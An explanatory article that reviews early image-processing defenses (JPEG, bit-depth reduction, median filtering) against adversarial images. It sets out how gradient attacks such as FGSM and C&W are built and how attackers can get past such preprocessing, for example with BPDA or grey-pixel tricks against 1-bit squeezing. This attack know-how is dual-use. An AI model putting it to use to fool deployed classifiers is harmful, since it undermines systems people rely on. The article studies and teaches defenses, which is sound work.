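# JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and median smoothing as defenses against adversarial images

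## Adversarial perturbations, and what JPEG, bit-depth reduction and median filtering do to them

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation, and any input altered this way an adversarial example. A perturbed photograph of a cat looks the same to a person, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly labels it as something else. Szegedy and colleagues first reported this weakness in deep neural networks, and also found that a perturbation computed against one network can mislead others.

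From 2016 on, researchers tried to remove adversarial perturbations with ordinary image processing. JPEG compression re-encodes the picture and drops fine detail. Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer levels of brightness for each colour. Median filtering, or median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The defender applies one of these operations to every incoming picture and passes the result to the classifier, which doesn't need to change. The operations are fast, and they all discard small details like those that make up a perturbation. Whether they remove enough of the perturbation depends on its size, its pattern and the underlying picture.

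### How attackers make a perturbation, and how researchers measure it

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, define an adversarial example as a misclassified picture x′ that an attacker makes from a correctly classified picture x by changing it within some limit ε. That limit is the perturbation budget, and it stands in for human eyesight, which is hard to model. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The size of the change, δ = x′ − x, depends on the measure, and three are common:

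- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. An attacker with an L∞ budget may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δᵢ²). It can stay small when many pixels each move a little.
- L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however much they differ.

Ordinary images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often give an L∞ budget in steps of 1/255. A budget of 2/255 lets each value change by up to 2.

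Most attacks borrow a tool from training. A loss function J measures how badly the network's output g(x) fits the true label y, and training software computes the gradient of J, the list of slopes that shows how to adjust each weight so that the loss falls. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute slopes for the pixels instead and move the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

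$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(g(x), y))$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to each value. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so changes too small to see add up to a large increase in the loss.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, which Xu and colleagues call the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

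$$x_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_m + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(g(x_m), y))\big)$$

The clipping brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same procedure but starts from a random point inside the budget and projects back into the budget after each step.

Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) turns the problem round. It fixes no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. In the form that Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) give in *SHIELD*, the L2 version minimizes

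$$\|x - x'\|_2 + \lambda \max\big(-\kappa,\; Z(x')_k - \max_{k' \neq k} Z(x')_{k'}\big)$$

where Z holds the network's raw scores and k is the correct label. As long as the correct label leads, the second term is positive and pushes the search towards a wrong answer. Once another label leads by the margin κ, that term stops falling and only the distance is left to shrink. The weight λ balances the two, and the attack finds a good value by binary search. With κ = 0, the setting Das and colleagues used, the search stops rewarding the attack as soon as another label draws level, so the finished image tends to sit barely on the wrong side of the boundary between two labels. A small disturbance can push such an image back.

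The same experiments often include two more attacks, DeepFool and the Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA). DeepFool treats the boundaries between labels as flat planes and moves the image just across the nearest one. JSMA changes a few influential pixels by a large amount.

Xu and colleagues measured how differently these attacks change images. They attacked MobileNet, a small network, using 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. The FGSM figures are for an untargeted attack and the C&W figures are for a targeted one. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

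| Attack | Largest change (L∞) | L2 | Share of pixels changed | Success rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.008 | 3.009 | 99.4% | 99% | 0.02 |
| C&W, L2 version | 0.019 | 0.666 | 32.3% | 90% | 20.6 |
| C&W, L0 version | 0.898 | 6.825 | 0.3% | 100% | 608 |

FGSM moved nearly every pixel by about two grey levels. The L0 version of C&W repeatedly runs the L2 attack and freezes the pixels that matter least. It changed roughly 150 of the 50,176 pixels, some of them almost from black to white. An operation that removes one kind of change may well not remove the other.

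### Static and adaptive attackers

A defense T, such as a round trip through JPEG, transforms an image before the classifier g labels it. A static attacker ignores T and searches for an x′ that makes g(x′) wrong. The defender then computes g(T(x′)), hoping that T has undone the attack's effect. An adaptive attacker knows about T and searches for an x′ that makes g(T(x′)) wrong. Shin and Song's *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* describes this attacker as an adversary who changes how he generates examples to counteract the defense.

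Success against a static attacker shows only that T disturbs perturbations designed without taking T into account. Other perturbations of the same size might still pass through T intact.

The labels that papers give their attackers can hide whether the attacker knows about the defense. In their robustness tests, Xu and colleagues speak of "white-box attack techniques" and give the attacker full access to the trained model, but assume that the attacker does not know about the squeezing. Das and colleagues call the same situation a grey-box attack. The attacker is static in both cases. An adaptive attacker would need to know about the defense and also need gradients through T. The rounding in JPEG and bit-depth reduction has zero gradient almost everywhere, an obstacle that attackers later learned to get around.

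### JPEG step by step

The JPEG standard is the International Telecommunication Union's *CCITT Rec. T.81* (1992). A typical encoder processes a colour picture as follows.

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel (luminance, Y) and two colour channels (chrominance, Cb and Cr). Brightness is a weighted sum, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.
2. It shrinks the two colour channels, because people see less detail in colour than in brightness. The encoder of the Independent JPEG Group by default halves them in both directions, so that one colour value serves four pixels.
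3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and subtracts 128 from each value, which centres the range on zero.
4. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values of a block as the strengths of 64 wave patterns. These strengths are the DCT coefficients. They run from (0,0), a flat tone over the whole block, to (7,7), the finest pattern in both directions.
5. It divides each coefficient by the matching entry of a quantization matrix and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
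6. It packs these whole numbers into a file without further loss. A defender unpacks the file at once, so this step has no effect on what the classifier receives.

For a block with values s, the coefficient at horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

$$S_{vu} = \tfrac{1}{4} C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7} \sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx} \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

with C equal to 1/√2 at frequency zero and 1 elsewhere. The decoder then goes backwards. It multiplies each whole number by its matrix entry, inverts the transform, adds 128, limits the result to the range 0 to 255, enlarges the colour channels and converts back to red, green and blue.

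Steps 2 and 5 discard information. Shin and Song point out that the other transformations are reversible if the arithmetic is precise enough. In practice, a little more information is lost when software stores pixels as whole numbers.

JPEG's colour steps can already remove part of an attack. FGSM sets the sign of the change separately for each colour value. If it raises green by one level in a pixel and lowers red and blue by one, brightness rises by only 0.17, while Cb falls by 0.66 and Cr by 0.84. If two pixels in a 2 × 2 group change this way and the other two change the opposite way, an encoder that averages Cb and Cr over the group cancels the colour change entirely.

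Most of the work happens in step 5. ITU prescribes no default matrix, but an annex to the standard offers one example for luminance and one for chrominance, both derived from tests of what people can see. The Independent JPEG Group's encoder starts from these two. The luminance matrix is:

| v \ u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
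| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

Each entry in the quantization matrix is a step size, and the decoder can only return multiples of it. The steps are small in the upper left, for coefficients that encode broad shapes, and large towards the lower right, for those that encode fine texture. The chrominance matrix is coarser, with 99 for most entries.

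The quality factor q scales the whole matrix. In Debian's *jcparam.c*, a source file of the Independent JPEG Group's library, the scale is 5000/q per cent for q below 50 and 200 − 2q per cent from 50 upwards. Quality 50 therefore leaves the matrix unchanged, and quality 75, the library's default, halves it. At quality 100 the formula gives zero, so the code sets every step to 1. According to ITU, an image quantized with the halved matrix is usually "nearly indistinguishable" from its source. The table gives the steps for two coefficients after the library's rounding. It also gives the amplitude, in grey levels, above which a perturbation confined to coefficient (4,4) survives if the original coefficient is a multiple of its step.

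| Quality | Scale | Step at (0,0) | Step at (4,4) | Survives at (4,4) above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200% | 32 | 136 | ±8.5 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 68 | ±4.25 |
| 75 | 50% | 8 | 34 | ±2.1 |
| 90 | 20% | 3 | 14 | ±0.9 |

### A perturbation on its way through JPEG

JPEG's discrete cosine transform is linear, so the altered image's coefficients are the original's plus the perturbation's. The original and the perturbation interact only when the coefficients are rounded, which makes small cases easy to calculate.

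A perturbation might change the luminance of every pixel in one 8×8 block by ±1 grey level, with the signs + − − + + − − + along the top row. Each row below is either a copy of the top row or the top row with its signs flipped, following the same + − − + + − − + order down the block. Apart from its scale, this is the wave pattern of coefficient (4,4), so the perturbation changes only that coefficient. Each of the 64 pixels contributes 1/8, for a total change of 8. At quality 75, the quantization step for this coefficient is 34. If the original coefficient was a multiple of 34, the change is only 0.24 of a step and rounds to 0, so the decoder returns the same block as it would have without the perturbation.

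At ±5 grey levels, the same pattern has size 40, or 1.18 steps. This rounds to 1 step, which the decoder turns back into 34, so the perturbation survives at ±4.25 grey levels. At ±3, the size is 24, which rounds up to a full step, so JPEG makes the pattern stronger.

Brightening every pixel of the block by one level changes only the lowest-frequency coefficient, where the 64 contributions of 1/8 again add up to 8. The quantization step for that coefficient is also 8, so the change is exactly one step and is fully preserved, even though it alters each pixel by the same amount as the pattern that vanished.

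The effect of rounding depends on what we assume about the original coefficient. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of 34, a change of 8 crosses a rounding boundary about 24% of the time, and each crossing shifts the output by 34. Averaged over many blocks, the change is still 8, but it is concentrated in fewer, larger jumps. JPEG is more effective against small perturbations in photographs because their fine-texture coefficients tend to cluster around zero. Zero is a multiple of every quantization step, so rounding erases small changes to coefficients near it.

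The size of a perturbation also limits how much it can change the DCT coefficients. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so changing all 64 luminance values in a block by ±1 produces coefficient changes whose squares add up to 64. If the change is spread evenly, each coefficient changes by 1. The smallest quantization step at quality 75 is 5, so if the original coefficients are already multiples of their steps, all 64 changes round to zero. A perturbation of ±8 grey levels, spread just as evenly, changes each coefficient by 8, and 21 of the 64 changes survive rounding, all in the low-frequency corner of the matrix.

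Das and colleagues base their case for JPEG on this difference between frequencies. They argue that attacks do not try to preserve an image's frequency content and so tend to introduce high-frequency components, which quantization removes. This is plausible for static attacks, and Shin and Song also mention high-frequency components and random-looking dots that are sometimes visible in adversarial images. But this is a tendency of particular attacks, and the definition of an adversarial example does not exclude low-frequency perturbations. Anyone can look up the quantization matrix to see which frequencies have small steps. Its entries also reflect what human eyes miss, and a classifier may depend on different details.

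### Bit-depth reduction

Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixels themselves. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a depth of b bits, Xu and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\mathrm{round}\big(x\,(2^b - 1)\big)}{2^b - 1}$$

which leaves 2^b evenly spaced levels. On the scale from 0 to 255 the levels lie about 8 apart at 5 bits, 17 apart at 4 bits and 36 apart at 3 bits. At 1 bit only black and white remain. In a colour picture the operation applies to red, green and blue separately, so a reduction from 8 bits to 1 leaves 8 possible colours out of about 16 million. Xu and colleagues found it hard to tell colour pictures at 4 bits from the originals, while lower depths caused visible loss.

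Reduction to 3 bits divides a pixel value by 255, multiplies it by 7, rounds the result to an integer, and scales it back to the 0–255 range. Pixel values 100 and 108 become 2.75 and 2.96, which both round to 3 and come out as 109, so the rounding removes an attacker's change of eight levels. But 90 and 92 become 2.47 and 2.53, which round to 2 and 3 and come out as 73 and 109, so a change of two levels grows to about 36.

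As in JPEG, rounding erases most small changes and magnifies those that cross a boundary. At 3 bits there are 7 boundaries among the 255 steps between consecutive pixel values. If pixel values were spread evenly, raising them all by one level would move about 2.7% of them across a boundary, each by 36 levels, for an average of one level per pixel. Rounding would thus turn a slight change to every pixel into a large change to a few, with the same average. Only an experiment can show whether a classifier would then label the image correctly.

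Bit-depth reduction is more likely to remove a perturbation when pixel values cluster near the output levels. MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, is close to the ideal case. Xu and colleagues report that its images look nearly identical after reduction to 1 bit with a cutoff at 0.5. Their FGSM attack on MNIST changed pixels by about 0.3, which is too little to move a pixel near 0 or 1 across the cutoff.

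The same paper describes how an attacker who knows about the 1-bit defense could submit an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. People see plain grey, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white image the attacker chose. This is one reason the paper advises against using a single operation as the whole defense and instead compares the model's predictions before and after the operation.

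### Median filtering

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces the centre pixel with the median of the values in the window. In a 3 × 3 window, the median is the fifth of the nine values in order of size.

Suppose that all nine pixels in the window have the value 120 and an attacker sets one of them to 255. The sorted window then holds eight values of 120 followed by 255, so the median, which is the fifth value, is still 120. The altered pixel also falls inside the windows of its eight neighbours, where it is again one value among nine, so the filter removes it completely. The filter is nearly as effective in a region with some texture. If the nine values run from 112 to 128 in steps of two, the median is 120. If the attacker replaces the 112 with 255, the median moves only to the next value, 122, and a larger replacement would move it no further.

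If an attacker changes five of the nine pixels in the flat region to 255, the median (the fifth value in order) is 255, so the filter outputs the attacker's value. An attacker who alters at most four pixels cannot push the median outside the range of the unaltered ones, but one who alters five or more can set it to any value.

Xu and colleagues find median smoothing particularly effective against L0 attacks, whose changes resemble salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white specks). If an attack alters 0.3% of the pixels, 3 × 3 windows with five altered pixels will be rare unless the attack deliberately places them side by side. Xu and colleagues also use a 2 × 2 window and take the greater of the two middle values when these differ. In a flat region, this filter preserves the change if two of the four pixels are brightened but removes it if two are darkened.

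The median filter is less effective against dense perturbations. If every pixel in the window rises by 2, so does the median. Even a fine checkerboard of ±2 grey levels on a flat background passes through a 3 × 3 filter unchanged, because the centre and four corners of every window share a sign and outnumber the other four pixels. JPEG at quality 75 removes that checkerboard, because its largest coefficient, at (7,7), is about 13 and rounds to zero with a quantization step of 50. The median filter completely removes the single white pixel from the example above, but JPEG leaves a faint trace of it, because the pixel adds about 17 to the lowest-frequency coefficient of its block, where the step is only 8.

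Median filtering also damages clean images, because it removes details that fill less than half of the window. Straight edges between two areas are well preserved, since most of the window lies on the same side as its centre. A line one pixel wide covers only three of the nine pixels in a 3×3 window, so the filter deletes it along with any specks. Wider windows delete more detail. Das and colleagues tried sizes above 5, such as 7, but dropped them because the model's accuracy became extremely poor.

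## The first claims for JPEG, 2016 to 2017

One of the earliest measurements of JPEG's effect on adversarial images came from a study of cameras. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker can feed exact pixel values to the network, but a robot or phone app gets its images from a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. It still misclassified many of them. To understand what the camera did to the perturbations, they then tested simpler operations one at a time, including JPEG compression.

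### Counting the attacks that an operation undoes

Kurakin and colleagues introduced a measure that works for any image operation T, the destruction rate. It covers the images that the network labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share that the network labels correctly again once T has processed them. If c(x) is 1 when the network labels x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the rate over n images is

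$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} c(x_k)\,(1-c(x'_k))\,c(T(x'_k))}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} c(x_k)\,(1-c(x'_k))}$$

Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 600 of those. If JPEG restores the correct label for 300 of the 600, the destruction rate is 50%. The rate doesn't count any harm JPEG does to the 200 pictures that the network still labeled correctly after the attack.

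The experiments used FGSM, I-FGSM and a targeted variant of I-FGSM that moves the image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. At ε = 16, I-FGSM took 20 steps of one grey level each. For the photographs, Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate on 102 randomly chosen pictures and on a filtered set, in which the network had labelled every clean picture correctly and every attacked one wrongly with high confidence.

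| Attack | ε (grey levels) | Destruction rate, random pictures | Destruction rate, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| FGSM | 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| I-FGSM | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| I-FGSM | 8 | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| Least likely label | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least likely label | 8 | 86.3% | 88.9% |

With the iterative attacks, the more confident errors were easier to undo. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these attacks often reach high confidence through subtle co-adaptations between pixels, which printing and photographing destroy. FGSM's cruder perturbations survived this process best.

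The destruction rate doesn't count pictures that the network classified correctly before printing and wrongly after. With FGSM at ε = 16, photographing undid 12.5% of the successful attacks, yet the network's accuracy on the attacked pictures barely changed, from 36.3% before printing to 36.4% after. About as many other pictures must have gone from right to wrong.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the simpler operations on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ε at 16. The attacks ranked in the same order, with FGSM hardest to undo and the least-likely-label attack easiest. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-label attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG undid many more. Kurakin and colleagues plotted these operations separately but described the results together, reporting that the destruction rate could reach 80%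 to 90% against the iterative attacks and that no operation undid every attack. They also mention that median blur behaved much like Gaussian blur, and that several rounds of JPEG did about as much as one. The JPEG result is expected from the rounding, because after one pass most coefficients are already at multiples of their steps, and a second pass at the same quality changes little.

FGSM's resistance is also consistent with how JPEG rounds coefficients. In the example above, 21 of the 64 coefficient changes survived quality 75 when brightness changed by ±8 levels, and FGSM at ε = 16 can change it by twice as much. The iterative attacks change some pixels by less than the limit, so rounding can remove their changes more easily.

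The attacker in these experiments had the full architecture and weights of Inception v3 but did not account for the camera or JPEG. Kurakin and colleagues noted that their results therefore put a lower bound on the success of an attacker who models the camera while computing the perturbation. They did not propose JPEG as a defense, and they hoped later work would find effective defenses.

### JPEG against perturbations of different sizes

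Sixteen grey levels is a large perturbation. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested smaller ones, with ε at 1, 5 and 10 grey levels, and kept the JPEG quality at 75. It ran FGSM on the ImageNet validation images against OverFeat, an ImageNet network from 2013. The attacker again had full access to the network and ignored the compression. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that JPEG restored.

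| ε (grey levels) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of the loss won back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58% | – | – |
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

At ε = 1, the recovery could be almost complete for a single picture. OverFeat classified a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, correctly with probability 0.99. After an FGSM step of one grey level, the top label was "rock crab" with probability 0.93, and after JPEG it was "agama" again with probability 0.96. The average recovery was smaller. The mean probability of OverFeat's label for the clean picture fell from 0.61 to 0.13 under attack and rose to 0.41 after JPEG. At ε = 10, that mean was 0.04 both before and after compression.

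Almost every random array of pixel values looks like static, so natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Dziugaite and colleagues call this part the data subspace. Training teaches a network to classify photographs correctly but hardly constrains its answers on other images. They supposed that adversarial examples lie just outside the data subspace, and that moving them back into it would restore the correct answers. Nobody knows how to compute that move. But ImageNet consists of JPEG files, so the set of all JPEG images, the "JPG subspace", contains the data subspace, and compressing an image moves it into this larger set. If the perturbation is at right angles to the JPG subspace, compression should remove it and leave the photograph.

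The results support only a loose version of the idea that JPEG projects images back onto a subspace. FGSM perturbations at ε = 1, 5 and 10 have the same direction and differ only in size. A true projection removes anything orthogonal to the subspace, whatever its size, so a perturbation that vanished completely at ε = 1 would also vanish at ε = 10. A perturbation that points mostly but not entirely out of the JPG subspace would leave a remainder that grows with ε, which would fit the measurements. Plain rounding would also fit them, since it erases changes up to about half a rounding step and lets larger ones through. Accuracy figures can't distinguish between these two explanations. Dziugaite and colleagues proposed settling the question by examining the discrete cosine transform of adversarial images, but left that for later.

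The clean pictures also fit the hypothesis imperfectly. Before the attack, the experimenters rescaled every photograph and cropped it to 221 × 221 pixels. Rescaling blends neighbouring pixels and shifts them relative to the original 8 × 8 blocks, so even an unattacked picture was no longer exactly what a JPEG decoder would return. Compressing these clean pictures lowered the mean probability that OverFeat assigned to its original label.

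Dziugaite and colleagues used a control to test a simpler explanation, that adversarial perturbations are fragile and almost any disturbance spoils them. They computed the change that JPEG made to each adversarial image at ε = 1, randomly shuffled its values among the positions in the image, and added the shuffled change to the same adversarial image. This "JPG noise" has the same largest value and Euclidean length as the real change. Accuracy was 23% on untreated adversarial images, 48% after real JPEG, and 7% after adding JPG noise. The benefit therefore depends on where JPEG makes its changes, and their size alone doesn't account for it. However, shuffling also destroys the frequency pattern of the change, so the control is equally compatible with an explanation based on high frequencies and one based on subspaces.

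Dziugaite and colleagues did not recommend JPEG compression as a defense. It did little against their largest perturbations, though even these were barely visible to an untrained eye. They concluded that it was "far from a solution" and that they didn't yet understand why it reversed small perturbations. To get past it, an attacker would only have needed to increase the FGSM step from one grey level to ten.

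### Lower quality settings and "vaccination"

In May 2017, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues made a stronger claim for JPEG in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, a forerunner of SHIELD. They criticized the earlier work for testing only quality 75 and leaving the network unchanged. They varied the quality factor and retrained the network on compressed images.

Their case for JPEG was that people often can't see adversarial perturbations, and JPEG drops detail that people don't see, so it should drop the perturbations. As in SHIELD, they expected JPEG to work by removing high frequencies, which they compare to selective blurring. They also argued, much as Dziugaite and colleagues had, that compression moves an image back towards the region where natural pictures lie. The weak step is the assumption that invisible perturbations are high-frequency, because the uniform change of one grey level in the earlier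 example is invisible but contains no high frequencies.

Das and colleagues ran their experiments on two datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes of road signs, whose images they rescaled to 48 × 48. They trained a small convolutional network on each dataset, reaching 82.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 97.83% on GTSRB, and attacked both networks with FGSM and DeepFool. The attacker had full knowledge of the network but none of the compression.

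As the quality factor fell from 100, JPEG at first undid more of the attacks, but past a certain point their success rate began to rise again. The quantization steps show why there should be a turning point. At quality 20 the scale is 250%, so the step at coefficient (4,4) is 170. If that coefficient would otherwise be zero, a pattern confined to it must exceed about ±10.6 grey levels to survive, whether it comes from the attacker or from the picture's own texture. The step for a block's average brightness is 40, so the average can only take values 5 grey levels apart. Once the rounding has removed most of the perturbation, coarser rounding mainly removes parts of the picture and adds visible block edges that were absent from the network's training images. Eventually this reduces accuracy more than removing the rest of the perturbation improves it.

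As JPEG quality drops, accuracy falls sooner on small images than on large ones. A CIFAR-10 image contains only 16 brightness blocks, so damage to one block affects a sixteenth of the image. Das and colleagues saw accuracy fall at low quality on CIFAR-10 but saw no comparable fall on the larger GTSRB images, and they also attributed the difference to image size.

Das and colleagues reported one result that is hard to reconcile with the high-frequency explanation. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the steepest improvement came at quality 100, where every quantization step is 1 and the rounding removes almost nothing at any frequency. To explain this, they pointed to the colour channels, which the encoder shrinks at every quality setting. If DeepFool puts much of its change into colour, the shrinking would remove it. They also noted that DeepFool makes the smallest change it can, so a slight disturbance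 of almost any kind might restore the correct classification. The shuffled-noise control used by Dziugaite and colleagues would have helped to separate these possibilities, but they had applied it only to FGSM.

To deal with the harm at low quality, Das and colleagues fine-tuned the original network on pictures at quality 100, then fine-tuned the result at quality 90, and so on down to 20. This produced nine networks, and starting each from the weights of the last made training faster. They called the procedure vaccination, although they trained the networks only on compressed images, not adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 the vaccinated networks generally did better than the original on compressed pictures, especially at low quality. The network trained at quality 20 was the best of the nine on pictures at quality 20 and the worst at quality 100.

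The full defense compressed each incoming image at all nine quality levels, ran every version through all nine networks and chose the label by a vote over the 81 predictions.

| Pictures | Original network, no JPEG | Vote of nine vaccinated networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM (ε = 0.02) | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
| GTSRB, clean | 97.83% | 98.59% |
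| GTSRB, FGSM (ε = 0.08) | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| GTSRB, DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

These figures are much better than OverFeat's, but they reflect more than compression. The attacks in the table targeted the original network, which isn't one of the nine that vote. Each of those nine has its own weights and therefore slightly different boundaries between labels, so a DeepFool image that barely crosses the original network's boundary may not cross theirs. Retraining alone could account for part of the recovery. Measuring that part would require a vote among networks retrained without compression, which the table doesn't include. Das and colleagues did find that attacks on the original network carried over to the vaccinated ones, but less so as the training pictures became more compressed.

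They also attacked each vaccinated network individually and found that most of the others were not much affected. They expected an attacker to target one network at a time, and relied on the others to outvote the one under attack. They did not report an attack on the whole vote. If an adversary learned of the scheme, they suggested, the defender could choose another set of qualities and quickly train another ensemble. That helps only if an attack on one set fails against the next, which their experiments did not test.

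### JPEG and 3-bit colour on ImageNet

In late 2017, Guo, Rana and colleagues at Cornell University and Facebook AI Research tested simple operations on full-sized photographs against a wider range of attacks. Their paper, *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG at quality 75 and bit-depth reduction to 3 bits with three other operations. One averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops of the picture. The other two, total variation minimization and image quilting, rebuild the picture, and the group recommended these two. They presented the work in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

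The target was ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network with about 76% accuracy on clean pictures. The attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and the L2 version of C&W. To compare them on one scale, the group measured the average length of the perturbation relative to the length of the image:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert x_n - x'_n\rVert_2}{\lVert x_n\rVert_2}$$

In one of their examples, I-FGSM with a limit of 0.03 per value, or about 8 grey levels, gives 0.075 on this scale. They strengthened the C&W perturbations by multiplying them, once computed, by a factor of at least 1, which moves an image further past the boundary between labels. This removes an advantage that the defense had in the DeepFool tests of Das and colleagues.

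Guo and colleagues ran three experiments that matter for JPEG and bit-depth reduction. In their "grey-box" setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights but doesn't know about the defense, and the network was trained only on ordinary pictures. Without a defense, FGSM succeeded 80% to 90% of the time and the other attacks succeeded nearly always. All the operations undid part of the damage. Averaging over random crops did best, giving correct labels for 40% to 60% of the attacked pictures. The results for JPEG and 3-bit reduction appear only as curves on a plot, without numbers in the text.

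In the next experiment, they trained a new ResNet-50 for each operation, using pictures processed the same way, and reused the old adversarial images. They call this black-box because the attacker has never seen the new network. This training "dramatically" improved every defense, including JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Das and colleagues gave part of the reason when they explained vaccination. A 3-bit picture shows bands where the original had smooth shading, and a network trained on such pictures doesn't mistake the bands for objects.

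But this experiment changed two things at once. The new network had been retrained on images processed with the operation, and the attacker had computed the perturbations on a different network. In the third experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the second advantage by generating new adversarial images against the retrained networks, then applied the operations as before. They judged JPEG and bit-depth reduction to be "weak defenses" in this setting, while the other three operations still allowed correct labels for up to half of the images. Training on compressed images was therefore not enough to protect a network once the attacker had its weights. The ensemble of Das and colleagues had also benefited from being tested on attacks computed against a different network, at least in the results in their main table.

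The paper calls the third experiment white-box in one place and grey-box in another. It describes an adversary who knows which operation the defender uses, but the attacks ran on the retrained network alone, with no JPEG or rounding step in front of it, so the attacker had no method for taking that operation into account.

### The argument from missing gradients

Guo and colleagues believed that for some operations such a method would be hard to find. All four attacks need the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels. If an operation T stands in front of the network g, the chain rule gives

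$$\nabla_x J(g(T(x)), y) = \left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z J(g(z), y)\Big|_{z = T(x)}$$

The first factor describes how the processed image responds to tiny changes in the original. The second is the network's ordinary gradient at the processed image. The rounding in 3-bit reduction makes the first factor zero almost everywhere, so the product is also zero and FGSM doesn't move any pixel.

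Gradients can pass through a median filter. Its output is always one of the pixels in the window, so the slope is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the others. Guo and colleagues therefore thought median filtering was probably a weak defense, though they didn't test it. They concluded that a strong defense should be both non-differentiable and random. Randomness forces the attacker to find a perturbation that works for every version of the picture the defense might produce. JPEG and bit-depth reduction are non-differentiable because they use rounding, but they always treat a given picture the same way. Guo and colleagues took the third experiment as a sign that randomness was especially important, and ranked these two operations below the methods they recommended.

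The argument shows that searching by gradient fails, but not that the combined system has no adversarial examples. A slope describes only infinitesimal changes. In the 3-bit example above, the slope at a pixel value of 90 is zero, but raising the pixel to 92 changes the output by about 36 grey levels. Adversarial examples can therefore exist in large numbers even though the gradient is zero at almost every point. The third experiment also counts against relying on non-differentiability, because the attacks got past JPEG and bit-depth reduction without using any gradient through them. Within months, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described BPDA, which gets around the missing gradients of both operations by running the real operation forward and treating it as the identity when computing the gradient.

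None of the four groups tested an attacker who searched for a perturbation that would still fool the network after compression. Their accuracy figures are therefore upper bounds for an attacker who knows about JPEG, since that attacker can always submit the image an uninformed attacker would have made, and may find a better one. OverFeat's 48% at one grey level is the most that JPEG could retain against an informed attacker with the same network and budget, and the experiment does not show how much lower such an attacker could push it. Kurakin and colleagues had already expected attacks that model the transformation to do better, and Shin and Song later built one for JPEG.

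## Feature squeezing: detecting attacks with bit-depth reduction and median smoothing, 2017

In 2017 Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing, which uses bit-depth reduction and smoothing to detect adversarial images so that the system can reject them. This is an easier goal than labeling the attacked images correctly, which Das and colleagues and Guo and colleagues wanted the classifier to do. A drone that detects an attack could return to its base, for example, and a company that runs a classifier online could trace the customers who send adversarial images.

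### Less room for the attacker

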